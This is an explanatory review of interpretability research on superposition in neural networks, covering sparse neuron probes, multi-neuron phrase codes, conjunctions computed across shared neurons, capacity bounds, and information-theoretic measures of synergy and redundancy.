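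*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes two regimes of superposition. In partial representation, a network stores more features than it has dimensions but drops some, as the five-feature network does at 80%. In full representation, it stores them all, as that network does at 90%. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) claims to fully describe the toy model's geometry using the subspaces that groups of features share. Rotating the axes doesn't change these subspaces.

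A more basic limitation is that features in the original toy model share dimensions, but calculations don't share weights. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) describes it as highly unlikely that real networks use separate weights for each calculation.

### Searching for a few neurons with a probe

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for these codes in real language models. They used seven Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, ranging from 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons to 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons. They tested more than 100 features in ten categories, including the language of a text, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people.

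They used k-sparse probes. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a feature from a network's activations, and a k-sparse probe uses at most k neurons. The researcher collects texts with and without the feature, records the activations in one layer, chooses k neurons, and fits a weight for each so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. The researcher then tests the probe on new texts.

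Choosing the neurons is the hard part, because there are so many possible sets. A layer of the Pythia model with one billion parameters has 8,192 neurons, which can form about 92 billion sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues compared several alternatives to testing every set. The simplest scores each neuron by the difference between its average activation with and without the feature, and keeps the k neurons with the highest scores. Another fits a probe to many neurons with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, then keeps the k neurons with the largest weights. A variant repeatedly discards some neurons and refits the probe to the rest. The most thorough method, optimal sparse probing, searches for the provably best set, but the researchers limited it to 50 preselected neurons and one minute of running time.

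The table gives average F1 scores over all models and features, using the best layer for each. F1 combines precision (the share of the probe's detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it detects), and a perfect score is 1.

| How the neurons were chosen | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 |
| Largest difference in averages | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 |
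| Largest weights in a penalised probe | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 |

The simplest method did almost as well as the optimal one and took 0.3 seconds instead of 53. But all the methods began with neurons that had a large difference in averages, so a neuron that helps only in combination with another could drop out before the search started.

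Scores for randomly chosen neurons (top row) rose even more than scores for well-chosen ones as k increased from 1 to 8, because almost any extra neuron contains some relevant information. A higher score with more neurons therefore doesn't by itself show that those neurons form a code.

### The "social security" neurons

A language model receives "social security" as two tokens, although the phrase means something different from either word. Early layers probably have to recognise a huge number of such phrases, so Gurnee and colleagues expected to find superposition there. They chose 21 compound words and, for each one, collected 2,000 short passages ending with it, 4,000 ending with its first word followed by a different one (such as "social media"), and 4,000 ending with its second word after a different one (such as "national security"). The probe's only input was the activations at the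 last token. Because the 8,000 other passages each contained one of the compound's two words, the probe could not succeed by detecting just one of them.

Many single neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but when Gurnee and colleagues ran the models on a much wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. For example, neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". The test alone could have led a researcher to label it the "prime factors" neuron. Looking only at its strongest responses would also be misleading, because in a run over 10 billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 came from German words that begin with "Schönhe".

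For "social security", they found three neurons in the same layer that mostly did not respond to the near neighbours. Each also responded to other phrases, sometimes more strongly than to "social security". Yet the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. The invented numbers below show how this can happen.

| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
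|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| social media | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| first unrelated phrase | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| second unrelated phrase | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |

No threshold on neuron A detects "social security" without also detecting the first unrelated phrase. A threshold of 10 on the sum works because the phrases that strongly excite one neuron have little effect on the other two. It would still give a false positive for an unrelated phrase that raised neuron A alone to 13.

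Two-word phrases suit such a code very well. Only one of them can end at any given token, so the third case, where the pair code fails badly, never arises. Each phrase is also either present or absent, and a neuron can detect it by adding evidence for the previous word to evidence for the current word. The sum is clearly higher for a match than for a near miss.

Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model, and they showed similar results for all 21 compound words in three early layers. A few examples can't establish that the features outnumber the neurons, but the researchers argue that this is plausible because models recognise so many names, facts and phrases that they are unlikely to have a neuron for each.

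In early layers of the one-billion-parameter model, the 50 best single neurons predicted the compound words better than the 50 best random combinations of neurons. This favours a code that uses a few particular neurons over one spread evenly across the layer.

The weights offer some indirect evidence. In theory, two dimensions can hold any number n of features that never coincide, spaced evenly around a circle. For each feature to read 1 and all the others 0, the squared length of the directions and the threshold must be

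α² = 1 / (1 − cos(360°/n)) and b = −α² · cos(360°/n)

This gives α² = 1.45 and b = −0.45 for five features, and about 127 and −126 for 50. With 50 features, the correct feature scores 127 before the threshold and its nearest neighbours score 126, so an error of 1% could confuse them. Storing more features therefore takes larger weights and more negative thresholds. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the layers. They point out that the calculation describes compressed storage rather than shared neurons, and that something else might explain the pattern in the weights.

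In vision, Klindt and colleagues found similarly indirect signs of extra features. They extracted up to 512 directions from a layer of 256 neurons in an image classifier. The images that most excited a direction looked more alike, on average, than those that most excited a single neuron. This advantage didn't shrink when they extracted more directions than there were neurons. That is compatible with superposition, but it doesn't show that the network uses all 512 directions.

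### Neurons that seem to have one job

Gurnee and colleagues expected features that describe a whole passage, such as its language, to have dedicated neurons. These features matter for predicting almost every word and occur alongside many other features, so interference would be damaging. Recognising French also means adding up many small clues, so there may be no sharp line between the feature being present and absent.

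Probes with k = 1 did find neurons of this kind, mostly in the middle layers. One responds to French, another to US patent documents, and a third, in the one-billion-parameter model, to the word "return" only in Go code. A unit-by-unit explanation works well for these features. Setting the French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the model's prediction error on French text by 8% and barely changed its error on other text.

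In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the error by only 0.2%. That model has more than 40 times as many neurons, so others may perform much of the same function.

These neurons may have more than one meaning. The French neuron also responds to French names in other languages, and many of the neurons for code do not activate in comments. These exceptions are easy to reconcile with the labels, but a neuron could also respond to some very rare feature that did not appear in any of the sampled text.

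### Other reasons why more neurons help

A probe for athletes might do badly with one neuron and well with five. Superposition would explain this, but Gurnee and colleagues discuss several other possible explanations.

"Athlete" may be a union of narrower features. Separate neurons respond to the names of players in different sports, and adding their activations detects athletes without any neuron serving two unrelated features. In a union, only one neuron is active for each athlete, whereas all three "social security" neurons are active at once. Larger models may have more unions. For example, a single neuron for words in capital letters might be replaced by separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A probe for capitals would then need more neurons in the larger model, even though each neuron is more specific.

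A feature may also be an intersection of simpler features. To detect living female footballers, a model might combine neurons for "living", "female" and "footballer". All three would be active together, as they would be in superposition. To distinguish the two cases, we have to look at what else excites each neuron, as with the car pair and the colour-and-shape pair. Everything that excites the "female" neuron would have something to do with women. The other phrases that excite the "social security" neurons have no apparent connection with social security or with one another, so superposition explains those neurons better.

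Sometimes the researcher has picked a category that the network doesn't use. One neuron that scored well for passive verbs responded to all of them, but also to neighbouring prepositions and some participles. Its high recall and low precision suggest that it represents a broader feature. However, a polysemantic neuron shows the same pattern, and all the compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision.

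The choice of examples can hide such a mismatch. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations in running text. The rest came from section headings, which are rare enough to go unnoticed in a random sample of text without titles.

Steady improvement with k can also mean that no small group of neurons encodes the feature. Probes for false statements kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where they reached 90% accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that these probes were detecting the model's response to an unexpected ending rather than a feature for falsehood.

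Finally, a probe can't show whether the network uses the neurons the probe selects. When Gurnee and colleagues removed single neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation, the models' answers barely changed. Other neurons may carry the same facts, or the models may have computed them in earlier layers. Arora and colleagues provide better evidence of use because they chose neurons by their effect on the output. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. For questions about the capital of a given city's state, small sets of neurons encoded the step from city to state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

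### Newer language models

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) repeated the probing experiments on recent Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate features, since neurons in these models can take large values of either sign. They also tested transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate a layer of neurons using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

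Probes on single neurons did well on 113 tasks covering topics such as sentiment, language and code. Across eight models, the best neuron had an average AUC of 0.84–0.88, and using 16 neurons raised this to 0.89–0.93. (AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random example with the feature higher than one without it.) Probes on transcoder features did slightly worse at every number of features tested.

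Two-word phrases gave a different result. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 of them, again with near neighbours that contained only one of the words. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, one neuron gave an average AUC of 0.85 to 0.89, while eight gave 0.98 to 0.99. Eight neurons also did better than one in Qwen 3 4B. Gurnee and colleagues' account predicts this pattern, and these tests covered far more phrases and newer models than theirs.

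Shabalin and Piotrowski then checked whether the neuron the probe chose for each phrase responded most strongly to that phrase. In Gemma 3 4B, the text that most strongly activated the neuron contained the phrase in 0.0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for transcoder features. They warn that a probe can score highly even when the unit it selects does not represent the concept. For example, one of their transcoders for Qwen 3 4B had a match rate of only 2.6%, while another with a similar AUC had a match rate of 21.7%.

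The warning applies more to labels for single neurons than to joint codes. In a superposed code, we would expect each neuron to respond most strongly to some other phrase, as happened with the German words. The match rate doesn't show whether the eight neurons together respond most to the right phrase, which would be the closer equivalent of the "social security" result.

The match rate for neurons was much higher in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, at 20.1%. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many groups of neurons but uses only a few groups for any one token. It has about 92,000 neurons per layer, compared with about 10,000 in Gemma 3 4B. If phrases share neurons because there are too few for each phrase to have its own, more phrases should have their own neurons in a model with more neurons. One model is not enough to confirm this, especially since mixture-of-experts models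 differ in other ways too.

The evidence partly supports the contrast between early and late layers. Some transcoder features are near copies of a single neuron. In 11 of 13 transcoders, these made up a larger share of the active features in the second half of the model than in the first. In one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, the share rose from 22% to 53%. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest this may be because early neurons are more polysemantic. Even in later layers, a neuron's label may describe only its strongest activations. When a language model saw only the strongest examples, it matched passages to neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B about as well as it matched them to transcoder features. When the examples covered the full range of activations, it did worse with neurons than with transcoder features.

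Late layers can also combine polysemantic neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active in layer 22, but no dedicated "red" neuron appeared. Transcoder features that mixed two to four neurons isolated the colour. When such a feature was active, its main neuron's activations formed a cluster separate from those for the neuron's unrelated uses. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard this as preliminary evidence that recombining neurons can resolve real polysemanticity, but they are unsure how far the model itself represents the features that transcoders find.

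## Conjunctions computed by a shared set of neurons

Before any neurons can store "social security" as a feature, the network has to compute it from the two words. For inputs x and y that are each 0 or 1, a single rectified neuron can compute "x and y":

ReLU(x + y − 1)

The result is 1 if both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. A conjunction of four inputs works the same way, with 3 subtracted instead of 1.

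*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes the obvious way to compute many conjunctions, which is to give each its own neuron. The number of neurons needed grows quickly, since 100 inputs form 4,950 pairs. If the layer has fewer neurons than conjunctions, some neurons must help compute several, and their activations become ambiguous. Computing each conjunction on several neurons, and grouping it with different conjunctions on each, can resolve the ambiguity.

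### Feature channel coding

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, call this arrangement feature channel coding. They study networks that compute Boolean expressions, which combine true-or-false inputs with "and" and "or". In their own illustration, the inputs x3 and x6 meet on neurons 4 and 10. With simplified weights, the calculation has three steps:

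1. Positive weights send both x3 and x6 to neuron 4, and both to neuron 10.
2. Each neuron has a negative bias, so one input alone can't activate it. With weights of 1 and a bias of −1, both neurons compute ReLU(x3 + x6 − 1).
3. The next layer reads the two neurons together, for example by averaging their activations.

The pair of neurons encodes "x3 and x6". These neurons compute whether the feature is present, whereas in the pair code described earlier, each feature was already present and raised two activations.

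One neuron would be enough if x3 and x6 were the only inputs. Suppose, though, that a second conjunction, "x1 and x5", uses neurons 4 and 7. (This second code is invented.) The three neurons now compute

neuron 4 = ReLU(x1 + x3 + x5 + x6 − 1)

neuron 7 = ReLU(x1 + x5 − 1)

neuron 10 = ReLU(x3 + x6 − 1)

| Inputs present | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 10 | Average of 4 and 10 ("x3 and x6") | Average of 4 and 7 ("x1 and x5") |
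|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x3, x6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x1, x5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x1, x3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1, x3, x6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

Neuron 4 outputs 1 for any two of its four inputs, but only two of the six possible pairs are conjunctions the network needs. An accurate label for neuron 4 would be "at least two of x1, x3, x5 and x6", but we can't use that label to work out which conjunction is true. We can work it out from the averages as long as no more than two inputs are present, because a true conjunction gives 1 and a false one gives at most 0.5. A threshold of 0.75 separates them.

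The last row shows how this can fail. Neuron 4 receives three inputs and outputs 2, which raises the average for "x1 and x5" to 1 even though x5 is absent.

### Why larger sets help

A stray activation matters less in a larger set. If the two conjunctions had ten neurons each and still shared only one, a true conjunction would give a false reading of 0.1 for the other instead of 0.5. In the case with three inputs, the false reading would fall from 1 to 0.2.

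In a layer of fixed size, however, larger sets overlap more. Suppose each conjunction uses k neurons chosen at random from 1,000. Two sets then share k²/1,000 neurons on average, so a true conjunction causes an average false reading of k/1,000 for another. Raising k from 2 to 10 increases this average from 0.002 to 0.01.

But the large errors almost disappear. With two neurons per set, about one pair of sets in 250 shares a neuron, which is enough to cause a false reading of 0.5. With ten per set, a false reading of 0.5 requires five shared neurons, which happens for only about one pair in 130 million. The next layer can remove many small errors with a threshold, but it can't remove a large one without removing true signals.

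*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) used the same idea in a theoretical construction before anyone looked for it in trained networks. The construction averages over each conjunction's set of neurons to spread out the noise, then applies a threshold. It also works when the inputs are in superposition. The network recovers each input by averaging over that input's own set of neurons, then sends it to the sets for its conjunctions. Both steps are weighted sums, so Adler and Shavit multiply the two weight matrices together in advance, and the network never needs a separate neuron for each input.

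### Codes in trained networks

A conjunction leaves a recognisable pattern in the weights, so a researcher can look for it without running the network. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes the pattern for a clause of four inputs as four positive weights into a neuron, a negative bias, and a positive weight from the neuron to the output. The negative bias keeps the neuron inactive unless all four inputs are present.

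Small networks were trained to determine whether formulas such as "(x1 and x2 and x3 and x4) or (x5 and x6 and x7 and x8)", extended to more clauses, were true. Each input appeared only once in a formula. For a formula with eight clauses, a network with eight neurons reached 78.7% accuracy. Its weights showed clear codes for four of the clauses and weaker, more diffuse codes for the other four.

Some of these patterns could occur by chance. If every sign were a coin toss, a given neuron would match a given clause with probability 1/64 (1/16 for the four weights, times 1/2 for the bias and 1/2 for the output weight). Eight neurons and eight clauses give 64 combinations, so we would expect one match. Four clear codes are more than that, but the comparison is rough because it involves a single network and the clarity of a code also depends on the sizes of the weights.

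Better evidence comes from training. According to Kong and colleagues, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit found that the emergence of codes correlated closely with improvements in the network's performance. There is a plausible reason for gradient descent to produce them. When a clause is true and the network's output is too low, training raises the weights from the inputs that are present to every active neuron with a positive output weight. All four of the clause's inputs are present, so their weights rise together. Other inputs are present in only some of these examples, so their weights rise less consistently. Because this happens at every such neuron, several can end up computing the same clause.

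The eight-neuron network could in principle have computed the formula perfectly with one neuron per clause, weights of 1 and biases of −3. Its neurons mixed clauses because of how training went, not because of superposition.

### Splitting neurons

The correlation between codes and accuracy doesn't show that sharing causes the errors, so Kong and colleagues tested this by changing how much the neurons share. They split each neuron into two, gave each half a different part of the original input weights, and removed the smallest weights to keep the total number of non-zero weights the same. They then continued training the resulting 16-neuron network.

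| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original, 8 neurons | 78.7% |
| Split at random, 16 neurons | 88.7% |
| Split by clause, 16 neurons | 99.4% |

In the split by clause, the researchers used their knowledge of the formula to keep each clause's four inputs together, and clear codes appeared for all eight clauses. This is less surprising than the result of the random split, since the researchers had in effect given the network part of the answer.

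The random split helps because two clauses can interfere fully on a neuron only if all eight of their inputs reach it. If each input goes to either half at random, a given half receives all eight with probability 1/256. There are twice as many neurons, so the expected number of such collisions falls to 1/128 of its original value.

Random splitting also tends to separate the four inputs of a clause, which all stay on the same half of a given neuron only one time in eight. With eight original neurons, about a third of the clauses would have no neuron that receives all four inputs, which may explain much of the gap between 88.7% and 99.4%.

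Kong and colleagues added clauses to the formula while keeping the original network at eight neurons. The benefit of splitting grew at first, as they expected if more clauses cause more interference, but levelled off beyond about 16 clauses. They suggest that the network eventually runs out of capacity to separate clauses, even with the extra neurons. When they instead kept the formula at eight clauses and gave the original network more neurons, splitting helped less.

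### Reading every pair from one layer

In these formulas, each input belongs to a single clause, so a clause can have a set of neurons entirely or almost entirely to itself. Hänni and colleagues consider the opposite extreme, in which the next layer must be able to read the conjunction of any two inputs. In their construction, every input connects to a random selection of neurons, each with a bias of −1, and the set for "x1 and x2" is the neurons that happen to receive both.

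Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each input connects to a tenth of them. On average, an input reaches 1,000 neurons, two given inputs share 100, three share 10 and four share 1. The next layer reads "x1 and x2" by averaging the 100 neurons that receive both.

| Inputs present | Active neurons among the 100 | Reading for "x1 and x2" |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | all 100 output 1 | 1 |
| x1, x2, x7 | 90 output 1, 10 output 2 | 1.1 |
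| x1, x7 | 10 output 1 | 0.1 |
| x7, x8 | 1 outputs 1 | 0.01 |

With 1,000 inputs, the same layer would let us read 499,500 conjunctions, about 50 per neuron. The errors in the table are averages, and some pairs would have larger errors. To halve the typical error, we could connect each input to a twentieth of the neurons. Two inputs would then share only 25 neurons, and we would need four times as many neurons in total to restore the overlap to 100. The error therefore falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of neurons.

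Hänni and colleagues prove that, if only a fixed number of inputs can be present at once, the number of neurons needed for a given error grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. With constants left out, the expression in their proof is log⁸m/ε², which is about 518 million neurons for 1,000 inputs and an error of 0.1. Using one neuron per conjunction would take 499,500. The expression gives a smaller number than one neuron per conjunction only when there are at least several hundred thousand inputs.

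They also prove that all these conjunctions can be read out from a sufficiently wide layer even when its weights are entirely random, so a probe that detects a conjunction is weak evidence that the network learned to compute it.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network on this task to see which solution it would find. The network had 100 inputs, three of them present at a time, and usually 1,000 neurons. It learned to use every neuron to read every conjunction, rather than a small set of neurons for each.

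Each neuron's input weights took roughly two values, one positive and one negative, in no apparent pattern. Typical values were 0.1 for three quarters of the weights and −0.25 for the rest. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs present, their activations are:

| Weights from x1 and x2 | Neither present | x1 only | x2 only | Both present |
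|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive (A) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Only x1 positive (B1) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Only x2 positive (B2) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both negative (C) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 × (A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No single group computes "x1 and x2". Group A comes closest, but it is partly active when only one input is present, so the next layer obtains the conjunction by subtracting groups B1 and B2, which cancel that partial response. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, A would contain about 560 neurons, B1 and B2 about 190 each, and C about 60, so averaging within each group removes much of the noise from other inputs.

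The network used this dense solution even when it had 4,950 neurons, enough for one per conjunction. When ten or more inputs were present, it began to use simpler solutions, especially in layers with no more neurons than inputs. One of these gave 0.4 when one of the two inputs was present and 0.8 when both were, which is a sum rather than a conjunction.

Reading codes from signs would not work well here, because two given inputs both have positive weights into more than half of the neurons, as they would if the weights were placed at random. Newgas's result therefore limits how far feature channel coding can be generalised, but it doesn't contradict the evidence from formulas in which each input has one use.

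The theory gives a reason to expect different solutions for the two tasks. Adler and Shavit assign a separate set of neurons to each conjunction only when inputs appear in few conjunctions. They call an input "heavy" if it appears in more than m′^(1/4) conjunctions, where m′ is the total number of conjunctions. Heavy inputs instead get random sets of neurons that can be reused across conjunctions, much as in the construction by Hänni and colleagues. For the 4,950 conjunctions in Newgas's task, the threshold is about 8, and every input appears in 99, so all of them are heavy.

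Newgas calls his case "compressed computation", meaning that many calculations must pass through a few neurons, and distinguishes it from computing with inputs that are already in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its title. It reports that a baseline made by factorising a single matrix reproduces the general shape of a trained model's loss curve, although the trained model reaches a lower loss. So even when a task is designed to require shared computation, a small network can do well on it partly for other reasons.

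### How many conjunctions a layer can compute

A layer can store exponentially many features as nearly perpendicular directions, but Adler and Shavit prove that it can't compute nearly as many. They prove this by counting the information that the weights have to hold.

Suppose a layer must compute 1,000 particular conjunctions in a particular order, out of the 499,500 pairs that 1,000 inputs can form. Each conjunction is one of roughly 499,500 choices, so specifying the whole list takes about 1,000 × log₂(499,500), or 18,900 bits. If each weight holds 8 bits, that requires about 2,370 weights, and a single square matrix needs at least 49 neurons on each side to hold them. For 2,000 conjunctions the information doubles, but the minimum rises only to 69 neurons, because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of neurons.

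A set of n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n such features. This bound holds for any activation function, even if the network is wrong on some fraction of inputs. It is strictest when the outputs must come in a fixed order. Adler and Shavit's construction nearly reaches the bound and makes no errors, but it assumes a fixed limit on how many inputs are present at once, and the number of neurons it needs grows exponentially with that limit.

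The table compares their results with those of Hänni and colleagues, leaving out constant factors and, in the second and third rows, powers of logarithms.

| Task | Neurons needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of m inputs, with a separate line for each input | a power of log m | Hänni and colleagues |
| All pairs of m inputs, with the inputs in superposition | √m | Hänni and colleagues |
| A deep circuit with m features in each layer | m^(2/3) | Hänni and colleagues |
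| m′ chosen conjunctions, with inputs and outputs in superposition | at least √(m′ log m′), at most √m′ · log m′ | Adler and Shavit |

The lower bound in the last row doesn't apply to the first row, where a layer can apparently compute far more conjunctions than n², because the tasks are different. When the layer has to provide every pair, there is no list to specify. The information about which conjunction is which is in the weights of the next layer, which are not counted in the first row. The bound would apply if those outputs had to fit back into a layer of the same width.

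Deep circuits are harder to compute because small errors from one layer enter the next and can grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues place an error-correction layer after each layer of conjunctions. A network of width d can then compute a circuit of width d^1.5 on nearly all inputs with few features present. For 1,000 neurons, that is about 32,000 features. Adler and Shavit's construction gets closer to d², or a million features, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) links this near-quadratic capacity to the threshold that Adler and Shavit apply after each stage.

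All these results assume that features are strictly present or absent and that few are present at once. Hänni and colleagues consider both assumptions uncertain for real networks. They say it is still unknown whether even a significant fraction of real features are sparse.

### Evidence from larger networks

Most of the evidence for feature channel coding comes from networks with a single hidden layer that compute Boolean formulas. Kong and colleagues went beyond these networks by splitting neurons in image classifiers. Some classified CIFAR-100 and ImageNet photographs from the outputs of CLIP, a much larger model that OpenAI trained on images and text, while others learned from the raw images. Accuracy consistently increased when the classifiers had more neurons but the same number of non-zero weights.

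This shows that sharing neurons reduces performance outside Boolean tasks too. The result is weaker evidence for the codes themselves, because nobody knows the correct "clauses" for a photograph. The researchers had to estimate from the weights which inputs belong together, and a wider, sparser network could also do better for other reasons. They leave transformers to future work.

Hänni and colleagues point to indirect evidence of error correction in language models. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, slightly changing the activations within certain regions hardly affects the output, as if later layers were removing small errors. They call this evidence weak, and it doesn't show which features the model was computing.

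The three "social security" neurons would be a natural place to look for a feature channel. Tracing the weights would directly test whether "social" and "security" each push all three neurons towards their thresholds, with neither word alone enough to activate them.

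## Measuring what a pair adds to its members

The three "social security" neurons detect the phrase much better together than separately, but adding almost any neuron to a probe tends to raise its score. To find what a pair adds, we have to subtract what each member contributes alone. Researchers do this either by measuring how much information the activations carry about a feature or by measuring how much the network's performance drops when they remove the units. The two methods can give opposite results for the same pair.

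### Information in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has 1 bit. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a feature F whose possible values f have probabilities p(f) is

H(F) = −Σ p(f) · log₂ p(f)

Four equally likely images have 2 bits of entropy, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify which one was shown. A feature present in a quarter of inputs has only 0.81 bits, because guessing "absent" is usually right.

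The mutual information I(F; A) is the average reduction in this uncertainty when we learn the activation A:

I(F; A) = H(F) − H(F|A)

Here H(F|A) is the uncertainty that remains, averaged over the values of A. Mutual information is 0 if A is unrelated to F and equals H(F) if A reveals F completely. For two units, the measure of what the pair adds is

S = I(F; A1, A2) − I(F; A1) − I(F; A2)

In the car pair described earlier, unit 1 responds to cats' faces and cars, and unit 2 to dogs' snouts and cars. Suppose the network is shown a cat, a dog, a car or an empty scene, each equally often. The value of S depends on the question we ask.

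| Feature F | Unit 1 alone | Unit 2 alone | Both units | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a car? | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Which of the four images is it? | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Is it an animal? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is an exclusive-or, so the answer is yes when exactly one of the two units is active. If unit 1 is active, the image is equally likely to be a cat or a car, and if it is silent, the image is equally likely to be a dog or an empty scene. Either way, we know no more than before about whether the image shows an animal. Each unit alone gives 0 bits, and the pair gives 1 bit.

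At the other extreme, two units that both copy a fair yes-or-no feature give 1 bit each but only 1 bit together, so S = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A positive S indicates synergy, or information available only from the units together, while a negative S indicates redundancy, or information that each unit carries on its own.

A linear readout can't recover the exclusive-or. Suppose active units output 5 and a weighted sum must exceed a threshold t only for animals. The sums for the cat (5w1) and the dog (5w2) must each exceed t, so 5w1 + 5w2 must be greater than 2t. The sums for the empty scene (0) and the car (5w1 + 5w2) must each be at most t, so adding them shows that 5w1 + 5w2 can't be greater than 2t, which is a contradiction. The network needs an extra step, such as two neurons that compute ReLU(a1 − a2) and ReLU(a2 − a1), followed by a layer that adds their outputs. The mutual information is the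 full bit whether or not the network has that step.

In other cases of synergy, a weighted sum of the two units can read out the feature. In an earlier example, unit 1 responded to cats and cars, unit 2 responded only to cars, and the difference a1 − a2 detected the cat. Suppose cats and cars each appear in half of the images, independently, and unit 1 outputs 5 for either alone and 10 for both. Unit 1 then gives 0.5 bits of information about cats, because only an output of 5 is ambiguous. Unit 2 gives 0 bits about cats, but the pair gives 1, so S is 0.5. The label "cars" is accurate for unit 2 but doesn't indicate that the unit helps to detect cats. The probe searches described earlier could also discard a neuron like unit 2.

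### When synergy and redundancy cancel

A value of zero for S can mean that the pair has neither synergy nor redundancy, or that it has equal amounts of both. Suppose each of two units outputs 0 or 1 for a dark image and 4 or 5 for a bright one. Their outputs differ if the image contains an animal and match if it doesn't. F has four equally likely values: dark or bright, with or without an animal. Each unit alone reveals only the brightness, which is 1 bit, and together they reveal both brightness and whether there is an animal, which is 2 bits. S is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 because the 1 bit of redundancy about brightness cancels the 1 bit of synergy about the animal.

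Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, give a similar example with half a bit of redundancy and half a bit of synergy. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) recounts that earlier researchers usually measured the two with a single signed number and treated them as mutually exclusive. In larger sets, a signed number can also fail to distinguish them. One standard extension of S to three units, which corrects for pairs as well as single units, gives +1 bit both for three copies of a feature, which is pure redundancy, and for a three-way exclusive-or, which is pure synergy.

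Williams and Beer proposed partial information decomposition, which divides the information from two units into four parts: redundancy R, the information unique to each unit (U1 and U2), and synergy Y.

I(F; A1) = R + U1

I(F; A2) = R + U2

I(F; A1, A2) = R + U1 + U2 + Y

Subtracting the first two lines from the third gives S = Y − R, which explains the cancellation. But the three equations have four unknowns, as Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, so one of the parts needs a separate definition. Williams and Beer defined redundancy by calculating how much each unit reveals about each value of F, taking the smaller amount for each value, and averaging those amounts over all values.

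Other definitions give different answers even in simple cases. Suppose one unit detects cats, another detects dogs, and the images show a cat, a dog or an empty scene equally often. Each unit gives 0.92 bits of information about which of the three it is, and the pair gives 1.58, so S is −0.25.

| Definition | Redundancy | Unique to each unit | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
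| Redundancy is the smaller of the two units' total information | 0.92 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Synergy is what the pair loses when its joint statistics are rearranged | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0 |

Riedl and Rosas describe the second definition as standard for variables that follow bell curves and as an upper bound on redundancy for other variables. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the third. Among all joint distributions that preserve each unit's own relationship with F, this definition uses the one in which the pair reveals least about F. In this example F determines both activations, so only one such distribution exists and the synergy is zero.

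Each answer has some merit. Williams and Beer count a third of a bit of synergy because only the pair can confirm that the scene is empty. One could equally treat "no cat" and "no dog" as two separate pieces of evidence that need no synergy term.

The best-known objection to the 2010 definition concerns the second row of the car-pair table, where F is the identity of the image. The two units are independent and each provides a different half of the information needed to identify the image, yet the definition gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, credit this objection to Harder and colleagues, whose *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) proposed a replacement based on a geometric argument. Many others followed, and Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches.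 Mathematicians have shown that no definition can have all the properties people want from such a measure, and there is no consensus on which to give up.

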